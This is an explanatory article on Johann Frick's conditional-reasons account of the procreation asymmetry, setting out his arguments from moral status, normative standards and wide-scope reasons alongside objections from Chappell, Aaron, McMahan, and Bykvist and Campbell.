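# Johann Frick's conditional reasons account of the procreation asymmetry

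## What is the procreation asymmetry, and why is it hard to defend?

The procreation asymmetry is a pair of claims in population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy about choices that affect who will exist and how many people there will be. The first claim is that if a person's life would be miserable, that is a strong moral reason not to create them. The second, the no-reason claim, is that if a person's life would be happy, that alone is no moral reason to create them. Many people find both claims obvious, but explaining why both should be true has proved "surprisingly difficult" (Bykvist and Campbell 2025, *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*).

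Johann Frick explains the asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being are conditional on their existing, and that procreating resembles promising in this respect. He published this argument in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry* (2020). An earlier version is the first chapter of his Harvard dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People* (2014). The definitions and cases below follow the dissertation.

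A "happy" life here is one worth living, and a "miserable" life is one worse than no life at all, whichever theory of well-being is correct. The words "by itself" limit the no-reason claim to the good that the life would do for the person living it. A couple may still have excellent reasons to have a child who would delight its grandparents or grow up to cure a disease.

### Origins and versions

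Both claims appear in Jan Narveson's *Utilitarianism and New Generations* (1967). Narveson was defending utilitarianism against the stock objection that if we must produce as much happiness as possible, we must have as many children as possible, provided they would be more happy than not. He replied that utilitarian duties concern people whose happiness an act would raise or lower. A happy newborn is not happier than before, because the child did not exist before. Narveson compared the objector to a king who promises his subjects an increase in the general happiness and delivers it by annexing a city of very happy Martians, which raises the average without benefiting any of the original subjects.

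A miserable newborn is not more miserable than before either, so Narveson needed a further argument for why we should not have miserable children. A duty to relieve the suffering of anyone who suffers can be broken only if such a person exists. Having a miserable child leads to a breach of that duty, but declining to have a happy child cannot breach a duty to make people happy, because there is no child to whom the duty was owed. Narveson saw that, by this reasoning, having almost any child would break a duty to make everyone as happy as possible, since almost every child will foreseeably fall short of that. He concluded that utilitarians have no such duty. He also asked, in passing, whether a duty to keep promises commits us to making as many promises as we can.

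Decades later, Narveson summed up the main point of the 1967 paper as a commitment to making people happy, not to making happy people. The name "the Asymmetry" comes from Jeff McMahan's review essay *Problems of Population Theory* (1981), which also criticised a defence Narveson had given in a paper after 1967. McMahan pointed out that if coming into existence can neither benefit nor harm a person, we can explain why there is no reason to create the happy child, but not why there is a reason against creating the miserable one.

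McMahan's original wording, that a happy life provides "no (or only a relatively weak) moral reason" to create it, covers two views. Frick defends the stricter one, that there is no reason at all. He separates it from a claim about the value of outcomes, that adding a miserable life makes the world worse but adding a happy life does not make it better. Consequentialists usually derive our reasons from the value of outcomes, whereas Frick holds that the claim about outcomes is true because the claim about reasons is true. Other philosophers state the asymmetry in terms of permissibility, as the view that creating a miserable person is wrong but failing to create a happy one is not. This is weaker than saying there is no reason to create a happy person, since one can have a reason to do something and still be permitted not to do it.

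McMahan himself has recently defended the weaker view. *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?* (McMahan 2024) rejects the no-reason claim and ranks four reasons by strength, for goods and evils of equal size. The strongest is the reason not to harm someone who will exist anyway, followed by the reason not to create someone who would suffer the same harm, the reason to benefit someone who will exist anyway, and the reason to create someone who would enjoy the same benefit.

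McMahan acknowledges two problems with his view. First, most people who accept that there is a reason to create a happy person think it is weaker than the reason to create a happier person instead of a less happy one. His view makes this hard to explain, because a large good in place of nothing is a bigger gain than a large good in place of a moderate one. Second, his ranking may imply what Gustaf Arrhenius calls a "Sadistic Conclusion". If the goods in a life must exceed the evils by a wide margin before we may create it, then it is wrong to create some people whose lives would be worth living, and creating enough of them could be worse than creating one person whose life would not be worth living. McMahan still thinks his view is the most plausible one available, and he suspects that our ordinary beliefs about procreation cannot all be true.

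There are reasons to accept the strict version besides its fit with common sense. Frick borrows an example from the philosopher John Broome. When we judge the value of safer roads, we count the people saved but ignore the well-being of all their descendants, even though the descendants' total is usually far greater. If happy lives gave us reasons to create them, ignoring the descendants would be a huge oversight. Rejecting the no-reason claim can also lead to Derek Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion", that enough additional lives barely worth living can outweigh a loss to a population in which everyone was very well off.

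### How many people share the intuition

Frick does not offer a decisive argument against people who think we have reason to create happy lives. He thinks the disagreement is too basic for one, and that none is needed because so many people already find the asymmetry plausible. *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics* (Spears 2019) tested whether people do find it plausible.

Dean Spears, an economic demographer, recruited participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They read about a couple with two children who saw reasons for and against having a third, then judged whether various facts should count morally for having the child, count against it, or be irrelevant. Two of the facts were that the child would have an especially good and happy life, and that its life would be especially bad and not worth living. The main study had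 232 participants, and another 186 people rated these two facts on a nine-point scale. Nearly three-quarters of each group (74.1% and 74.7%) treated both facts as relevant. Only 12.5% and 15.1% gave answers that fit the asymmetry, and Spears found no statistically significant difference between this share and the share who thought neither fact relevant. People were more likely to give asymmetric answers when they saw the happy-life fact before the miserable-life fact, mainly among those who had done badly on a short test of trick arithmetic questions. Spears took this as a sign that some people are drawn to the asymmetry but give it up on reflection.

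Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that the answers do not measure what Spears wanted them to. The couple in the story are undecided, perhaps because they fear that a third child would be ill or unhappy. News that the child would be very happy removes that worry, so a participant with three boxes would probably tick "in favour". Or the participant may think that a life's joys weaken the reasons against creating it, such as the pains it will contain, without being reasons to create it. Aaron adds that the child's happiness might please the rest of the family, and that some participants may have had religious reasons in mind.

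Spears had anticipated the point about the family. In a follow-up with 264 people, half read that everyone else would be just as well off either way, and this made no difference to the answers. Aaron replies that participants might still have supposed the parents did not know this, which seems a stretch. His points about worries and weakened reasons are better, because holding the family's well-being fixed does not exclude them. He also noticed that in the two studies where participants judged a life at a given point on a scale from 0 to 10, the overall share who counted it in favour of having the child never exceeded roughly 47%, even for the best possible life.

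Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, concedes that no questionnaire is perfect and that the true figure is almost certainly not one of those in the original paper. But Spears questions whether the asymmetry can be a pre-theoretical intuition if isolating it takes so much philosophical care. Aaron's criticism makes it unsafe to say that three-quarters of people reject the no-reason claim, but it provides no evidence that most people accept it. A defence that begins from the intuition will have less to offer people who do not share it.

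### Two tests for a defence

Frick sets two challenges that any account of the asymmetry must meet to avoid looking ad hoc. He calls one the Objection from Benefit. We have pro tanto reasons, meaning reasons that other considerations can outweigh, to benefit people who already exist. Saving someone's life benefits them because it gives them more good life. Creating someone with a happy life gives them a whole good life. An account of the asymmetry must therefore explain why we have a reason to save a life but no reason to create a happy one.

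Frick agrees with McMahan that existence can be good for a person without being better for that person than non-existence, when the good things in the life more than make up for the bad. The objection relies only on this kind of good, called an existential benefit. Frick therefore does not answer it by saying that, since nobody would have been worse off had they never existed, creating people does not benefit them.

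The Objection from Symmetry starts instead from the claim about misery. If the fact that a life would be bad for the person living it is a reason not to create it, why is the fact that a life would be good for the person living it not a reason to create it?

The likely reply to both objections, that it generally matters more not to harm than to benefit, does not explain the asymmetry. Suppose that harms count three times as much as benefits of the same size. Raising an existing person's lifetime well-being by 80 units and creating a new person with 80 units are both benefits, so the rule gives them the same nonzero weight. Defenders of the asymmetry, however, think that there is a substantial reason to do the former and no reason to do the latter. There is no such gap with harms. Our reasons against creating a miserable life seem to Frick just as weighty as our reasons against making an existing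 life miserable. (McMahan suspects that the reasons against creating a miserable life are somewhat weaker, but thinks that the difference matters little.) Defenders must therefore explain why whether a person already exists makes so much difference to our reasons to benefit and so little to our reasons not to harm.

### Two cases and four theories

An account that passes both tests can still fail on a different problem, which Frick shows with two cases. He describes the lives in them only as "moderately happy" and "very happy"; the figures 40 and 80 are added here for illustration.

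In the Same-Person Case, a woman has conceived a child, X. If she undergoes a simple procedure that has no drawbacks during pregnancy, X will have a life at well-being level 80. Otherwise, X will have a life at level 40.

In the Non-Identity Case, a woman has decided to have a child but has not yet conceived. A different conception produces a different person, so when she conceives determines whether she has X, whose life would be at welfare level 40, or Y, whose life would be at level 80. She would sacrifice nothing by choosing the time that leads to Y.

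Almost everyone thinks that both women have a strong reason to choose the life at 80. In the Same-Person Case, the reason is that 40 is worse for X than 80. The reason is harder to find in the Non-Identity Case, because X has a good life and could not have had a better one, and if the woman has X, Y never exists to lose out. Parfit, who made the problem famous, held that there is no moral difference between such cases. Frick does not need that claim. One could think that choosing 40 wrongs X in the Same-Person Case and wrongs nobody in the Non-Identity Case, and still think that the reason to choose 80 is strong in both.

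The verdicts of four theories are as follows. A defender of the asymmetry wants "yes" in every column.

| Theory | Reason against creating a miserable life? | No reason to create a happy life? | Reason to choose 80 in the Same-Person Case? | Reason to choose 80 in the Non-Identity Case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totalism | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Presentism | No | Yes | No | No |
| Actualism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
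| Asymmetrical necessitarianism | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Totalism is the view that the world is better the greater its total of well-being minus ill-being, whoever has it. It explains why we have a reason to create Y instead of X in the Non-Identity Case, since Y's well-being would be 80 and X's would be 40. But a totalist must also accept a reason to create Y instead of nobody, and that reason is twice as strong, because it raises the total by 80 rather than 40.

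According to presentism, only the well-being of people who exist now gives us reasons. Frick finds a version of this view in David Heyd's work. Presentism directly implies the no-reason claim, but it also implies, unacceptably, that a child who does not yet exist has no claim on us even if its life would be nothing but agony.

Actualists count everyone who ever lives, given what we in fact do. If I create a miserable child, that child is actual and I have done something bad for it. If I decline to create a happy child, there is no actual person for whom I have done anything bad. Parfit described this as the best explanation of the asymmetry, though he rejected it. It implies that whether an act is wrong can depend on whether one performs it, and Frick shows that this can make every available choice wrong. Suppose we must create either J, who will live in agony for 25 years, or K, who will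 live in agony for 50. The sensible choice is J. But if we create J, only J's suffering counts, because K is never actual, so we should have created K. If we create K, only K's suffering counts, so we should have created J. Actualism fails more plainly in the Non-Identity Case. If the woman has X, then Y is never actual and X has no complaint, so an actualist has no ground for criticising her.

Later writers have tried to repair actualism. On "choice-dependent" theories, whether an act is permissible depends on whether the agent performs it. But Campbell and Kaczmarek (2025) argue in *The Parent Trap* that existing theories of this kind can require a woman to have a happy child at a sacrifice to herself merely because she could also have had a miserable child and benefited from it. They do not direct this objection at Frick, and they list his account among the alternatives that at least capture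 the core intuition.

Asymmetrical necessitarianism, which Ben Bradley formulated without endorsing, builds the asymmetry in directly. It adds up the positive well-being an act produces for people who will exist whatever we do, then subtracts all the ill-being it produces for anyone. It therefore counts a miserable child's suffering but not a happy child's happiness. It even gets J and K right, since it subtracts more for 50 years of agony than for 25. In the Same-Person Case, X will exist either way, so the extra 40 units count. In the Non-Identity Case, each child's existence depends on what the woman does, so neither 40 nor 80 units count, and the view wrongly implies that she has no reason to prefer either child. It fails here because it ignores the happiness of people whose existence depends on the act, which is also how it secures the no-reason claim. Frick traces the failure to the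 fact that presentists, actualists and necessitarians all ask whose well-being matters, when they should ask how it matters.

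## Why does Frick think there is no reason to create a happy person?

According to Frick, totalism and its rivals rest on the same mistaken assumption, that if a person's well-being matters, we have an unconditional reason to bring about a state of affairs that contains it. He thinks our reasons to make people happy come from the people themselves, so we can have no such reason on behalf of someone who never exists. He calls these reasons "bearer-dependent" in the dissertation and "bearer-regarding" in the 2020 paper.

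### The case against promoting well-being

On the teleological view, the only right response to something valuable is to promote it, or bring about as much of it as possible. Frick's main example of a teleologist is G. E. Moore, who asked which things "ought to exist for their own sakes" and held that the right act is the one that produces the most good. Such reasons are state-regarding because they are reasons to make a valuable state of affairs exist.

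Anyone who thinks that we should promote some value must also accept what Frick calls the Transfer Thesis. On this thesis, if there is a reason to increase the value among its existing bearers, there is also a reason to increase it by creating new bearers. Benefiting an existing person and creating a happy new one both add well-being, so a teleologist who accepts a reason to do the first has to give up the no-reason claim.

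Frick has two objections to this view. First, we can promote a property such as wisdom by making more people wise, but it makes no sense to "promote" a particular person. An ethics based on promotion therefore neglects the attitudes we have only towards particular people and things, such as loving, cherishing and respecting them. Second, totalism treats people as "fungible receptacles for well-being", containers that we could replace without loss as long as the contents stayed the same. Promoting happy lives instead of well-being would not solve this problem, because one happy life could still replace another. Frick thinks that well-being matters because people matter, and that totalists reverse this explanation.

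The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell objects that Frick conflates two distinctions. The first is whether or not a view gives us reasons to bring valuable things into existence. The second is whether it values a total or each individual separately. A utilitarian can value each person's well-being separately and still think that we should create more happy people. Suppose a rescuer can save only one of two strangers, and saves the one with slightly longer to live. A utilitarian who cares only about the total has nothing to regret, but one who cares about each stranger has reason to regret the death, because the survivor does not replace the person who died.

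If a bearer-regarding reason is simply one that comes from an individual, utilitarians can have bearer-regarding reasons too. If it is by definition a reason that we cannot satisfy by creating someone, then the complaint that utilitarians treat people as containers for well-being doesn't show that our reasons are bearer-regarding.

Chappell is right about this, but Frick's case does not depend entirely on the complaint. Frick himself says that totalism is not the only basis for rejecting the asymmetry and may not be the most plausible. He mentions Parfit's Wide Total Principle, on which we should give people the greatest net sum of benefits, including existential benefits. On that principle, we should create happy people because doing so would be good for them, not because they are mere containers, so Frick needs a separate argument against it.

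### Promises and justice

The Transfer Thesis looks absurd for many other moral values. We have strong reasons to treat each other justly. If justice were something to promote, we would also have a reason to create new people solely so that they could treat one another justly. It would also follow that no society could ever be perfectly just, because it could always add more citizens. Frick thinks that the demands of justice come from other people, who can ask us to live with them on terms that we can justify to them. He makes similar claims about liberty, equality, honesty, loyalty, health and safety.

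Promising is the closest parallel. You have a reason not to make a promise you won't be able to keep, but no reason to make a promise just because you will keep it. You might have other reasons to make one, such as to prove that you are trustworthy. On Frick's account, making a promise gives someone a right to a future act of yours, and until someone holds that right, you have no promissory reason to do anything. In the same way, he argues, our reasons to benefit a person are conditional on that person's existence.

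Aaron (2022), in *The Procreation Asymmetry Destabilized*, argues that these parallels are not evidence for the no-reason claim, because someone who thinks we do have a reason to create happy people can easily explain them. Suppose you are going to bring your friend cookies. You can promise to do so beforehand or just turn up with them. In many circumstances the promise makes nobody better off, so making and keeping it has no value. Making and breaking it is bad, since it disappoints your friend and damages trust. A teleologist, who thinks we should promote value and prevent disvalue, will therefore agree with Frick about which promises to make. And if the promise of a visit is the only thing that would brighten your friend's terrible morning, you do have a reason to make it and keep it.

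A happy life, unlike a kept promise, is good for someone. Aaron argues that creating a need and then meeting it seems pointless only when the result is no better than leaving things alone. If someone cannot scratch her own nose, you have no reason to make her want you to scratch it just because you would then do so. But if learning an instrument would be good for a child who wanted to play one, and the child would otherwise do something of no value, you have a reason to give the child that desire. A defender of the asymmetry could reply that a happy life, although good for the person living it, adds nothing to the goodness of the world as a whole. Aaron answers that this reply needs as much defence as the claim that there is no reason to create a happy person.

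His reply about justice depends on what kind of value justice has. If injustice is bad and just treatment is neutral, justice works like promising. If justice matters only because it makes people's lives go better, as some utilitarians have thought, then creating people who will treat each other justly is a way of creating people with good lives, and denying that we have a reason to do it only restates the no-reason claim. Principles of justice might instead apply only within a group of people who are already cooperating. Then even existing people have no justice-based reason to join, so justice lacks the gap between existing and new people that was puzzling in the case of well-being. Aaron also notes that we have a reason to extend happy people's lives, but no reason to extend people's lives merely so that they can go on treating each other justly.

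Frick could still be right about why we should keep our promises. But if his opponents can accept the same verdicts about promises and justice, we cannot use those verdicts to decide whether well-being works the same way.

In *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence*, Nebel uses the related idea of conditional goods to explain how a miserable life could be worse for someone than not existing even though a happy life is not better. Nebel models these goods on desires such as wanting a cavity filled if one is still alive next week. In *Asymmetries of Value-Based Reasons*, Li looks for a single explanation of the procreation asymmetry and similar asymmetries about acquiring desires and beliefs. Li sets Frick's explanation aside because desires and beliefs, unlike people, cannot have rights or dignity.

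### The argument from moral status

Frick's main argument for the no-reason claim starts from two senses of "matter". A state of affairs, such as people having clean water, matters in the sense that there are reasons to bring it about or welcome it. A person matters in the sense that we have reasons to take account of that person's interests, rights and claims. Frick holds that well-being matters in the first sense only because people matter in the second.

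Let S be a possible person and let *w* be a possible world, meaning a complete way that things could go. The statement "S is not happy in *w*" is true if S exists in *w* and is unhappy. It is also true if S never exists in *w*. Frick asks when its truth should concern us morally. His argument, lightly reworded, is this:

1. S's lack of happiness in *w* is a matter of moral concern only if S's well-being matters.
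2. S's well-being matters only if, and because, S matters.
3. S matters only if, and because, S has moral status, which rests on various properties of S.
4. S has properties in *w* only if S exists in *w*.
5. So S's lack of happiness in *w* is a matter of moral concern only if S exists in *w*.
6. If there were a moral reason to create S just because S would be happy, failing to act on it would be a matter of moral concern.
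7. If we fail to create S, S never exists, so by step 5 S's lack of happiness is not a matter of moral concern. There is therefore no such reason.

The third step is compatible with many theories of moral status. Frick thinks people have moral status because things can go well or badly for them and because they can have reasons and choose ends, but the argument would work equally well with a different list of properties. The argument also leaves room for reasons to benefit future people who will exist whatever we do. Frick uses this point to answer the Objection from Benefit, since rescuing someone, unlike procreation, benefits a person whose existence does not depend on the act.

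If the argument is sound, it also refutes the Wide Total Principle. Creating S may well benefit S greatly, but on Frick's view that benefit gives us a reason only if S exists, so it cannot be a reason to create S.

### What happens if we replace happiness with misery?

In the 2020 paper, Frick also puts the point in terms of regret. If our reasons to care about S's happiness come from S, then in a world without S there is no moral reason to lament the absence of S's happiness. Chappell responds by applying the same reasoning to misery. If our reasons to care about S's misery come from S, then in a world without S there is no moral reason to be glad that S's misery is absent. This seems to imply that we have no reason to avoid creating a miserable person. Nobody accepts that conclusion, so either the reasoning must be flawed or the two cases must differ in some relevant way.

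Footnote 38 of the 2020 paper contains Frick's account of the difference. He distinguishes the reasons we have *in* a world from reasons *against* a world. Take three worlds:

- In *w1*, S never exists.
- In *w2*, S exists and is miserable.
- In *w3*, S exists and is happy.

Frick claims that S can give us a reason against bringing about a world only if S exists in that world. S therefore gives us no reason against *w1*, where S does not exist. But S does give us a reason against bringing about *w2*, where S exists and suffers, and we have that reason even if we are in *w1*. So a person who never exists can still give us a reason not to create them.

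Chappell accepts all of this and asks why there cannot also be reasons *for* a world. If S's suffering in *w2* can count against *w2* from the standpoint of someone in *w1*, S's happiness in *w3* should be able to count in favour of *w3* from the same standpoint. S exists in *w3* and has every property that moral status requires. Frick's footnote does not rule this out, because it covers only reasons against worlds. If we leave out reasons for worlds from the start, we will of course find no reason to create anybody.

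The sixth step of the dissertation's argument suggests a partial defence. It tests a supposed reason by looking at what happens if we fail to act on it. If we ignore the reason against creating a miserable child, a child suffers, whereas if we ignore a supposed reason to create a happy child, no child exists. Because of this difference, the reversed argument is not an exact copy of the original.

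But someone who thinks that S's happiness counts in favour of *w3* need not accept Frick's version of the test. They can say that passing up *w3* matters morally because of how good S's life would have been, even though *w1* contains nobody to be concerned about. To exclude this reply, Frick has to assume that we can have a reason to benefit someone only if that person would exist even if we didn't act on it. Few people who doubt the no-reason claim will grant that assumption, so the argument is better at explaining what defenders of the asymmetry believe than at persuading their opponents.

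### Acting for someone's sake

In the 2020 paper, Frick also defends the asymmetry by appealing to what we can do for people's sake. Aaron reconstructs the argument as follows. Our reasons to benefit people, and to avoid harming them, are reasons to act for their sake. We cannot create a happy person for that person's sake, but we can avoid creating a miserable person for that person's sake. So there can be reasons not to create miserable people, but no matching reasons to create happy ones.

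Aaron grants the first premise and asks what "for someone's sake" means in the second. In a thin sense, you act for someone's sake if you act because of what would be good or bad for that person, rather than good or bad impersonally. In this sense, you can avoid creating a miserable person for their sake, since the life would be bad for them. But as McMahan suggested to Aaron in correspondence, you can then also create a happy person for their sake, since the life would be good for them.

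There is also a thick sense, in which you can act for someone's sake only if they exist, as when you do something for a friend. In this sense, it does seem impossible to create a happy person for their sake, because they don't exist before you act. But if you decide against having a miserable child, there is never anyone for whose sake you decided, so the thick sense gives us neither kind of reason. Since the thin sense gives us both, Frick needs another sense of the phrase, one that gives us a reason not to create miserable people but no reason to create happy ones. Aaron thinks Frick might try to get one from wide-scope conditional reasons, which are reasons to make a whole conditional true, but he argues that this fails too.

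### Do happy lives have any positive value?

Chappell's most serious objection is that Frick's view implies that human lives have no positive value. Breaking a promise is bad, and keeping one only avoids that bad outcome. If people are like promises, then creating someone can at best avoid a bad outcome, which creating nobody would avoid just as surely. Chappell thinks that respecting people requires wanting them to have good lives and being glad when they do, and that we fail to show this respect if we hold that a flourishing population is no better than a barren rock.

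The charge that Frick's view is bleak is partly unfair. His whole argument rests on the premise that people matter, but this does not commit him to wanting more people, just as loving your children does not commit you to wanting as many children as possible. He also thinks we have weighty reasons to make existing people very happy rather than moderately happy. However, Frick does hold, in the second chapter of his dissertation, that adding a happy life does not make the world better, other things being equal. Critics understandably find this bleak, especially when they think about human extinction.

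Frick cannot use the most common argument for preventing extinction, which appeals to all the happy lives that people would live if humanity survived. He thinks that self-interest and our attachment to the next few generations explain only part of our concern about extinction. For example, we think it worthwhile to look for asteroids that may not strike for thousands of years. Jonathan Glover imagined a drug that would make everyone now alive infertile, but so happy that they would not mind. Glover thought it would be wrong to take the drug, and many people agree.

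In the third chapter, Frick argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake, as many people think species, languages and great works of art are. He bases this on capacities such as complex language, moral thought and the making of art. Valuing something this way normally involves wanting it to survive. The philosopher G. A. Cohen observed that you cannot decide to cherish a thing only until something better comes along, though you can decide to value it on those terms. Frick concludes that each generation has a moral reason to help humanity survive, although other considerations can defeat it, such as conditions so bad that future people would have miserable lives.

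James Lenman had objected to this kind of argument. If humanity's special traits make it better for the species to last longer, they should also make it better for more people to exist at any one time, which he found implausible. Frick replies that Lenman assumes the only way to respond to value is to promote it. We can, for example, want Aboriginal culture in Australia to survive without wanting it to have as many members as possible.

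This is a good answer to the worry about extinction if humanity has final value. It answers less of Chappell's charge, because it locates the value in humanity and not in each happy life. If ten million people could keep humanity going as securely as ten billion, the other 9.99 billion happy lives would add nothing. Frick also separates the survival of humanity from the continued existence of human beings. He imagines generations that hatch from eggs after their parents have vanished without trace, and thinks that much of what we value in humanity would be lost although the species survived. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the value and extinction of humanity, cites this case as an example of writing about humanity as if it were almost a corporate entity, independent of its parts. Frick's view here somewhat resembles the one he criticized in totalists, whom he accused of valuing people only for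 what they contribute to something else. He could reply that each person would also matter individually once they existed, but that would still not be a reason to create them.

The argument also applies only once humanity exists. Frick points out that we do not regret the absence of humans from the age of the dinosaurs. In his view, this is because final value gives us reasons to help valuable things survive, not to want them to exist at as many times as possible. So humanity's final value gives us no reason to prefer that a lifeless universe come to contain billions of flourishing people rather than remain lifeless.

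## How can a conditional reason forbid creating a miserable person?

Frick's argument for the no-reason claim creates a problem for the other half of the asymmetry. If our reasons to care about a person's well-being depend on that person's existence, then a couple deciding whether to conceive a child who would be miserable seem to have no such reason yet. They would acquire one only by having the child, but a reason against having the child has to apply before they conceive, and even if they act on it and the child never exists. Frick replies that a conditional reason can still bear on whether we should bring about its condition.

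### Normative standards

Suppose you are thinking of climbing Mount Everest. You will need a working oxygen mask there, but not if you stay in the lowlands. Not having a mask is a reason not to climb, but having one is not by itself a reason to climb.

Frick describes your need for oxygen as a normative standard, a test that applies to some outcomes of a choice and not to others. A standard's "ground" is whatever gives it its force, and the standard applies only to outcomes in which its ground exists at some time. (He says "at some time" because we can have reasons to keep promises to people who have since died.) We have a reason to avoid any outcome that would fail a standard. The standard gives us no reason against an outcome that would pass, but also no reason to prefer it to an outcome where the standard does not apply.

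If I promise to walk your dog tomorrow, your right to have me do it grounds a standard, which I meet by walking the dog and fail by staying in bed. If I promise nothing, there is no standard for me to meet or fail. Similarly, Frick argues that when we create a person, that person's existence grounds a standard of well-being, which a happy life meets and a miserable life fails. If we create nobody, the standard does not apply.

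This matches the asymmetry, but only because Frick defines standards so that failing one counts against an outcome and meeting one does not count in its favour. He acknowledges this in the dissertation, and says it would be question-begging to rest the asymmetry on standards alone. He still needs his earlier argument from moral status to show that we have no reason to create happy people, and uses standards to bring both halves of the asymmetry under one account.

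### Wide and narrow scope

Frick thinks we can express these reasons in a more familiar form, as conditional reasons. There are two kinds:

- **Narrow scope:** If I do *p*, I have reason to do *q*.
- **Wide scope:** I have reason to (if I do *p*, do *q*).

A narrow-scope reason to do *q* arises only once I do *p*, but I have a wide-scope reason even before then. The wide-scope reason is a reason to make the conditional "if I do *p*, then I do *q*" true, which I can do either by doing *q* or by not doing *p*.

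Frick's principle for procreation, the Threshold Requirement, has wide scope. Lightly reworded, the principle is that I have a moral reason to (if I create a new person, give that person a life at least worth living).

Frick considers two objections to giving the conditional reason narrow scope instead. The first concerns children born with conditions, such as Tay-Sachs disease, that he thinks make a miserable life unavoidable. On the narrow reading, the parents of such a child would have a reason to make its life worth living, which nobody can do. Some philosophers deny that we can have reasons to do the impossible, but Frick takes no side on that. He finds the second objection decisive. On the narrow reading, all our reasons concerning the child's well-being begin when we create the child, so beforehand we have no such reason not to create it.

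One could try to repair the narrow reading by adding the principle that we have a reason not to create reasons we would fail to act on, but no reason to create reasons we would act on. Aaron replies that this principle is itself an asymmetry and needs its own defence. The principle also fails in the worst cases if we cannot have reasons to do the impossible. The parents of an incurably miserable child would have no reason to make it happy, so by having the child they would not create a reason they would fail to act on.

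The wide reading avoids both of Frick's objections. The reason applies before conception, and parents can always comply with it by not having the child, even when the child's misery would be incurable.

### From a conditional reason to a reason not to procreate

To conclude that a couple should not have a particular child, Frick needs detachment, the inference from a conditional reason and a further fact to an unconditional reason. Philosophers usually think this inference is invalid for wide-scope reasons, for the same reason that it is invalid for necessity. Necessarily, if there is water in the glass, there is something in the glass. But if there is water in the glass, it does not follow that there is necessarily something in it, because the glass could have been empty.

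Reasoning about means and ends also gives us grounds to resist detachment. On one popular view, we have a reason to (if we have a goal, take the steps necessary to achieve it). If merely having a goal let us detach a reason to take those steps, someone who planned to poison a neighbour would have a reason to buy poison.

Frick therefore adapts two more limited rules from the philosopher Patricia Greenspan. They apply only when part of the conditional is "unalterable", meaning that the agent can no longer change whether it is true.

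- **Rule 1:** If I have reason to (if I do *p*, do *q*), and it is unalterable that I do *p*, then I have reason to do *q*.
- **Rule 2:** If I have reason to (if I do *p*, do *q*), and it is unalterable that I do not do *q*, then I have reason not to do *p*.

Rule 1 gives the poisoner no reason to buy poison, because he can still give up his plan. But once I have had a child, I can't undo that, so Rule 1 gives me a reason to make the child's life worth living. If I haven't yet had the child, and its life would be miserable whatever anyone did, Rule 2 gives me a reason not to have it.

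Frick's conditional is a material conditional, which is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. The table below shows how this produces an asymmetry.

| What I do | I create a person | I give that person a life worth living | If I create a person, I give that person a life worth living |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create nobody | False | False | True |
| Create a happy person | True | True | True |
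| Create a miserable person | True | False | **False** |

The conditional is false only if I create a miserable person. If the only child I could have would be miserable, I can keep the conditional true only by having no child. If the child would be happy, the conditional is true whether or not I have the child, so the Threshold Requirement gives me no reason to prefer either option.

This solves the problem of timing by showing how a reason concerned with a person's well-being can apply before that person exists, and even if they never do. It is less clear whether it explains why there is no reason to create happy people.

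### Is this an explanation?

The Threshold Requirement and the two rules do not imply that we have a reason to create a happy person but, as Bykvist and Campbell point out, they do not imply that we lack one either. A totalist could therefore accept all three and add a reason to create happy people. Frick cannot exclude this by making the Threshold Requirement our only reason concerning well-being in procreation, because he needs other such reasons to explain why we should create the happier of two possible people.

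They also argue that the requirement counts too many choices as complying with a reason. In the table, someone who creates a happy person makes the conditional true, and so does someone who creates nobody, so each has done something they had a moral reason to do. This reason must be strong, since it is supposed to explain our strong reason not to create miserable people. But people who accept the asymmetry usually think the child's happiness gives no reason either to have a happy child or to have no child. They don't usually think someone choosing between the two will comply with a strong moral reason either way. Aaron notices the same oddity with promises, since I could satisfy my reason to (keep a promise if I make it) by never promising anything.

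Bykvist and Campbell suggest that the requirement could be repaired by treating it as a contrastive reason, which is a reason to do one thing rather than another. Here it would be a reason to make the conditional true rather than false, and it would apply only when both are possible. If my only options are to have a happy child or no child, I cannot make the conditional false, so I have no strong reason of this kind. But this repair makes the gap in the explanation more obvious, because a principle that does not apply to the choice between a happy child and no child cannot show that we have no reason to choose the happy child.

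A smaller problem concerns neutral lives, which are neither worth living nor worse than no life. These are not "at least worth living", so Rule 2 implies a reason not to create them, which seems wrong if nothing else counts against creating them. Bykvist and Campbell fix this by changing the threshold to "at least neutral".

### Aaron's negative conditional reason

Aaron shows that conditional reasons can also support the opposite conclusion. Suppose that, as well as Frick's reason, I have a reason to make it false that (if I create a person, I do not make them happy). I can make this conditional false only by creating a person and making them happy, so I have an unconditional reason to create a happy person.

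Aaron compares this to a rule against wasting talent. Suppose you must falsify the conditional "if you cultivate your gifts, the world gets no benefit from them." You can do so only by cultivating your gifts and putting them to good use.

If we accept both reasons, creating a happy person satisfies both, creating nobody satisfies only Frick's, and creating a miserable person satisfies neither. This view is symmetric because it gives us a reason to create happy people and a reason not to create miserable ones.

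Aaron uses this case to block a possible defence of Frick's claim that we can refrain from creating miserable people for their own sake, but cannot create happy people for theirs. Frick might say that "if I create a person" already assumes a person for whose sake we act in making them happy, and that any reason derived from the conditional is therefore also a reason to act for that person's sake. But Aaron's conditional refers to the person in the same way. If this makes Frick's reason against creating miserable people a reason to act for their sake, it should do the same for the reason to create happy people.

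Frick could reply that Aaron's reason is conditional only in form. Making Aaron's conditional false just means creating a happy person, so his reason is really an unconditional reason to create happy people. But as Chappell points out in *Against Conditional Beneficence*, we can rewrite Frick's reason in the same way. A reason to make "if *p*, then *q*" true is equivalent to a reason to avoid "*p* and not *q*". Frick's reason is therefore a reason to avoid a person having a miserable life, and Aaron's is a reason to create a person with a happy life. The disagreement is over whether we have both reasons or only the first. The conditional form does not settle this, because we can state each reason with or without a conditional.

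### The further asymmetry

Frick's defence must therefore rest on his claim that our reasons come from particular people. Bykvist and Campbell argue that this claim relies on a further, unexplained asymmetry, which in effect reaffirms the procreation asymmetry.

If every reason that comes from a person were, because it comes from them, conditional on their existence, this would explain why we have no reason to create a happy person. But it would also imply that a miserable person gives us a reason only if that person exists at some time. So if I decided against having a miserable child, I would have had no reason not to have one. Frick cannot accept this, because it would bring back the main defect of actualism, which is that whether I have a reason not to do something can depend on whether I do it.

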